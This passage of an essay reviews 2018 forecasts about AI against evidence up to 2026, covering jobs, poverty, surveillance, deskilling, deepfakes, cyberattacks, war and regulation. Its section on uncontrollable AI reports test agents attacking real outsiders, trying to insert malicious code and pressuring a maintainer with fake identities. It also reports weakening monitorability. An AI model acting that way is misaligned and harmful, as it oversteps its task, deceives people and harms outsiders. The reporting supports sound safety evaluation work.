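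Betsy Williams, a researcher at the University of Arizona, made a less exciting forecast that fits this evidence better than the hopes do. By 2030, she wrote, most AI in education would be "of middling quality (for some, their best alternative)". The Nigerian students may be among those for whom it is the best alternative. She also expected schools to teach the children of the rich and powerful to use AI, but not to use it on them. At least one American private school chain, Alpha School, is an exception. Its pupils learn academic subjects from adaptive software for about two hours a day, and most of its campuses charge tens of thousands of dollars a year.

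Many public schools are moving the other way. In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Ed Lyell, a professor at Adams State University, had predicted that teachers, school boards and administrators would resist change to protect their pay or their egos. His view of their motives seems unfair to the districts, because there is little good evidence that the technology helps, and students can easily use it to avoid thinking. It is not yet clear whether most students will have a good AI tutor by 2030, and a school ban does not stop them from using one at home.

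### Work

Four years earlier, Pew and Elon had asked 1,896 respondents whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025 (*AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, Smith and Anderson, 2014). 48% said yes and 52% said no. Between 2014 and 2025, the number of jobs in the United States grew by nearly 20 million, and unemployment fell from about 6% to a little over 4%. These totals don't show whether machines created more jobs than they displaced, because jobs can grow for other reasons. But many of the 48% had envisioned masses of unemployable people, and that has not happened.

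In 2018 the optimists expected AI to help people do their jobs (augmentation), and the pessimists expected it to do the work in their place (automation). Bob Metcalfe thought AIs would "handle parts of jobs" and make people more productive. Thomas Davenport, a professor of information technology and management at Babson College, pointed out that few managers in surveys said the goal of their AI projects was to cut jobs. He expected "some marginal job loss" and more creative work for everyone else.

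Hendler instead expected many white-collar jobs to disappear because fewer people could do the same amount of work, and gave law clerks and physician assistants as examples. He was looking ahead "a couple of generations", so it will be too early to judge his forecast in 2030. So far, the number of physician assistants in the United States has kept rising.

Many other respondents thought manual and service workers would lose their jobs first. Justin Amyx, a technician with Comcast, listed lawn maintenance, truck drivers and fast food. Uta Russmann, a communication professor in Vienna, mentioned blue-collar workers and supermarket shelf stackers. Karen Oates, who ran a workforce program at La Casa de Esperanza, had already seen low-paid workers lose jobs to robots and self-operating forklifts. Yet the United States had about 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, up from 1.8 million in 2018.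 Language models turned out to be better at office work than robots were at stacking shelves. Erik Huesca, president of the Knowledge and Digital Culture Foundation in Mexico, came closer when he wrote that investors wanted to replace "expensive professionals", although junior professionals seem to be the first affected.

The most detailed evidence comes from a team led by Erik Brynjolfsson, another 2018 respondent. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over, divided them into five groups, and compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

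Overall employment in these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Fortune (2026) reported that the gap was widening by roughly half a percentage point a month, though the later figures imply a little over a third of a point.

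Companies mostly achieved this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. That is close to what Hendler described, since a firm whose staff get more done can leave its next junior post unfilled. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where they use it mainly as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, as Metcalfe and Davenport would have expected. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, suggest one reason for the age difference. AI may be better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn through practice.

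The team does not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, other studies in the United States and Britain have also found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

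Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Canadian employers were also hiring fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics (2026) reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. A weak economy or some other general cause could explain that pattern and part of the American one. AI remains a plausible but unproven cause of young graduates' troubles.

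If AI were making workers much more productive, they should also be finishing more work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Someone still has to decide what to build, check that the software works and persuade people to use it, and faster coding adds to that work.

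Economists disagree about how much this will limit growth. Fortune describes a running argument between Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who expects much smaller gains. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He made that estimate before AI agents could do a day's programming, and it may well prove too low.

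Stowe Boyd, the founder of Work Futures, thought unrest over jobs would lead governments to regulate the spread of AI by the mid-2020s, perhaps by blocking fully autonomous freight. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

### Poverty and life satisfaction

Brynjolfsson's hopes in 2018 went well beyond jobs. He wrote that people could use AI to "virtually eliminate global poverty", but warned that it could also concentrate wealth and power, and said that neither outcome was inevitable. His claim about poverty can't be tested, because it is about what people could do, and continued poverty might only mean that they chose badly.

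In June 2025 the World Bank estimated that 808 million people, or 9.9% of the world's population, were living in extreme poverty. In 2018 its latest figure was 10%, for 2015. The two percentages are not comparable, because the Bank has since raised the poverty line from $1.90 a day to $3.00, partly to reflect new price data. Measured against a constant line, the share has fallen slowly since 2018, despite a rise in 2020 caused by the pandemic. In 2024, using a line of $2.15, the Bank projected that 7.3% would still be in extreme poverty in 2030, more than double its goal of 3%. Barring a sudden change, the world will not have virtually eliminated poverty by then.

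Baratunde Thurston defined "better off" as feeling more valued and happy, which calls for a different measure. The World Happiness Report uses a Gallup survey in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best life they can imagine. The average across countries has stayed at about 5.5 since 2018, even during the pandemic. By that standard people are, on average, neither better nor worse off, but ratings have changed a lot in some places. They fell among young people in the United States and Canada, for example, starting well before chatbots.

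The evidence so far does not show that AI has made these figures better or worse. Since 2018 the world has had a pandemic, a surge in inflation and several wars, any of which could hide a modest effect of AI in either direction. Most people in extreme poverty live in sub-Saharan Africa, where many have no internet access, and ChatGPT had been available for less than three years when the World Bank made its 2025 estimate. An average could also stay the same because large effects cancelled out, for example if AI improved people's health care but made their working lives more anxious.

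Clay Shirky, a writer and a vice president at New York University, was optimistic because earlier labor-saving devices "correlated with increased health and lifespan". Lifespans have also risen alongside AI. According to the United Nations, global life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021 and recovered to 73.3 by 2024, but COVID-19 explains most of that movement. One anonymous respondent anticipated the difficulty of identifying AI's effect, writing that many factors would affect human welfare and "it will be difficult to separate them". Researchers can isolate the effect of a single tool, as they did by screening half of the Swedish women without AI, but they have no comparison group for the whole world.

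## Have people lost control, privacy, skills or security, as the worried respondents feared?

Some of the harms respondents feared in 2018 have happened. Police have jailed innocent people because of face-recognition errors, convincing fake videos have become cheap to make, and criminals are using AI agents to break into computers. There is much less evidence that most people have lost control of their lives or the ability to think for themselves.

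### Automated decisions and surveillance

Andrew McLaughlin, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, predicted that AI would "enable hidden discrimination and arbitrary penalization" in insurance, job seeking and performance assessment. A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many companies use to handle job applications, alleges such discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age-discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the ruling did not decide whether it does.

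Experiments show that such bias is possible. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) gave three language models résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. But human recruiters discriminate too. When Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. Software is easier to check than a recruiter, because a tester can submit the same résumé a thousand times under different names. Rejected applicants can't do this, so McLaughlin was probably right that much of the discrimination would be hidden, and it is still unclear how common it is.

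An anonymous principal architect at a large technology company, quoted by Elon University, expected "vicious regimes" to track their citizens at all times and jail innocent people who had been misidentified. Such mistakes have also happened in a democracy. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a security video. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In January 2025, the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after such a match. The architect also predicted that victims would have "no hope of appeal", but Williams sued and won a settlement in 2024. Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone.

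David Brake, a senior lecturer in communications at the University of Bedfordshire, imagined someone who faced repeated document checks because an algorithm had detected that they knew undocumented immigrants. In 2025, US immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government databases. The app makes identity checks much easier, but officers choose whom to scan, whereas the algorithm in Brake's example singled people out by their acquaintances.

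Several respondents saw China's Social Credit System as a sign of what was coming. Simon Biggs, a professor of interdisciplinary arts at the University of Edinburgh, thought such a system would determine everyone's rights. So far even China has not introduced a single national score for its citizens. Its system consists mostly of blacklists, for example of people who ignore court judgments, and rules for companies. Biggs's specific forecast looks wrong, though China watches its citizens closely by other means.

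Michael Roberts, the first president of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, made a less dramatic prediction that has held up better. He wrote that an assistant becomes more useful the more it knows about its user, and he suspected that convenience would continue to overwhelm privacy. People now tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and let agents read their email. They may not control what happens to those conversations afterwards. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and the users had no say in the decision.

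### Who controls AI

Mark Surman, the executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, expected AI to keep concentrating power and wealth in "a few big monopolies" in the United States and China. He was right about the countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large computing systems. The United States had about 75% of their total computing power and China about 15%. Companies' share of the total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, so the share owned by universities and governments fell.

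"Monopolies" is less accurate, because the leading firms compete hard and one of them, Anthropic, did not exist in 2018. The main counterweight to these firms is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. A hospital in Nairobi can run one on its own computers, and no company in California can switch it off. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. But they are Chinese, so they do little to spread the development of AI beyond the two countries Surman named. Running a large model for millions of people also takes the expensive computers that the big firms own.

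Surman also expected most people to be worse off, which is still undecided.

### Skills and companions

Charles Ess, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, wrote that convenience "almost always comes at the cost of deskilling". *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the study that best fits his description. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that points out possible precancerous growths. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This could mean that the doctors had come to rely on the software, but the study was not a randomized trial, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also explain the drop.

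Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, ran a controlled experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so the first group may have been keener to learn.

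The experiment was small and tested people within minutes, so it can't show how they would do after a year on the job. It also measured a failure to learn, whereas Ess feared that people would lose abilities they already had. His forecast has some support for particular tasks, but he worried most about losing judgment, empathy and love, and about people forgetting that these had ever existed.

Judith Donath, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, predicted that by 2030 people would consider a "bot confidant" essential for psychological well-being. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Donath foresaw the habit when few others did. But using an AI companion doesn't mean needing one, and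 about 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person.

Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. This does not show that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to try them, or something else, such as moving to a new city, may lead to both.

Donath also worried that bots would seem like friends while working for "sellers of goods" and politicians. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for some American users. The company says the ads are labeled and don't influence the answers. If so, they are more like ads in a magazine than the sales pitches from a seeming friend that Donath described, though OpenAI both produces the answers and sells the ads.

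### Fake media

Thad Hall, a political researcher, expected fake video and audio to "explode" until reality was hard to discern. Fakes have since proliferated. X made it easy to edit photographs of people with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

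People are also bad at spotting fakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Most of those fakes were cruder than today's.

Hall went further and thought that no one would know what was true, but the evidence on politics is more reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. They argued that the deceptive ones could have been replaced by equally misleading content made cheaply without AI. Voters mostly learn about candidates from many sources, but a single fake nude circulated by classmates harms a teenager even if everyone knows it is fake.

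Sam Gregory, the director of the human rights organization WITNESS, expected AI to surround each person with fake media chosen to suit them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea with nearly 77,000 British adults, who discussed political issues with chatbots. The chatbots changed people's minds, but tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Filling the conversation with facts and figures worked much better, and the most persuasive chatbots also made more false statements. Gregory may have been right about the danger, but wrong to expect it to come from tailoring.

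### Cyberattacks

John Leslie King, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought that people would find "evil things" to do with AI and do them. He expected a continuing fight like the one between hackers and security staff, which describes autumn 2026 well. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software designed to test an organization's defenses. They ran it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Open models therefore help criminals, even though they also limit the power of a few firms.

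The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. AI mainly makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which increases the risk to organizations that delay installing updates. Defenders have gained as well. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. As of early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

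The respondents who forecast more AI-assisted cybercrime were right. It is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more by 2030. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, a prediction that will be easier to check.

### War

Biggs also expected that by 2030 armies would routinely use AI to kill people, and far more effectively than in 2018. This has largely come true in Ukraine. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year. A pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone can follow it and fly the last stretch by itself, even if the enemy jams the radio signal.

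In these systems a person still chooses the target, but whether that will remain the rule is disputed. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

Biggs was wrong to expect that war would affect societies less because people would no longer do the fighting themselves. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones on an enormous scale, yet hundreds of thousands of their soldiers have been killed or wounded.

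### AI that people cannot control

A few respondents feared AI itself would become the threat. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risks, saw a significant risk before 2030 from "swarms of AI empowered drones or even non-aligned human-level AI". An aligned AI system reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set. Michael Dyer, an emeritus professor of computer science at UCLA, thought general AI would become an existential threat only in the second half of the century. Steve Crocker, who helped develop the ARPANET's first protocols, ranked concerns about AI well below the danger of nuclear war.

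The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, came across a small example of misalignment in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs they acted against real people or organizations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

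AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, but it had given them internet access, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led agents to believe that they could not succeed without going beyond the task. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under such conditions and was more surprised by the unrestricted internet access. His criticism of the setup is fair, but the setup doesn't fully explain the attacks, because agents sometimes attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

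*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test to investigate whether Mythos 5 believed that its targets were part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

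Other checks have been more reassuring. Anthropic searched a large set of its test records and found no cases as severe as four it already knew about. In those four, Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances.

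The July incident shows that an AI agent can act against real people without being asked to, but not that the agents wanted power or would have resisted being switched off. They did not try to break out of AISI's test environment, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behavior is outside tests.

Turchin's forecast is therefore undecided. Dyer's late date looks doubtful, because he assumed that AI would stay specialized for decades, and today's models already do many kinds of work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved" and reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. Crocker's ranking cannot be tested, because a world that avoids both disasters provides no evidence of which was more likely.

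### Laws and agreements

Many respondents wanted countries to deal with these dangers together. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, predicted that "humanity will come together to cooperate". Edson Prestes, a robotics professor in Brazil, called for both national and international laws. Mechthild Schmidt Feist, who coordinated digital communications courses at New York University, thought "global, enforceable legislation" was necessary but highly unlikely. No such legislation has been passed so far.

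Jenni Mechem, who gave no details about herself, thought the best hope might be democratic governments that regulated as the European Union had done on privacy. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most ambitious attempt at such regulation. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses, including the kind of social scoring that Biggs feared. Since August 2025 the developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue.

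The act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, evaluating workers, and pricing life and health insurance, almost exactly the areas that McLaughlin named. Those rules were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone them until December 2027. The act also exempts military AI, so it doesn't cover the weapons that worried Biggs.

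The newest international agreement is much weaker. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so most of the countries and companies that Surman had in mind are free to ignore it.

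Britain hopes to bring in more countries when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Its planned "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, and if they joined, the compact would be more important than the Paris Call. For now it is only a proposal. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, wrote in 2018 that people might not know how to regulate AI by 2030 but needed to be "on the right track by then". The EU may be on the right track, but the world as a whole has barely started to regulate AI.

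Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, was most worried about "worry itself." He expected a moral panic to cut off AI's benefits, and thought governments should set limits only after people had misused the technology. The history of the AI Act partly supports him. The European Commission drafted it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the draft had hardly considered. But there is little sign that early limits have done much harm. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, and the service returned after about four weeks.

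The United States handled sexual deepfakes roughly as Jarvis recommended, by waiting for evidence of misuse before legislating. Congress acted in May 2025, after years of abuse, and gave websites another year to set up a system to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. The flood of Grok images came during that year. Waiting can produce better-targeted laws, but it leaves the first victims unprotected, and there might be no chance to legislate after the kind of disaster Turchin feared.
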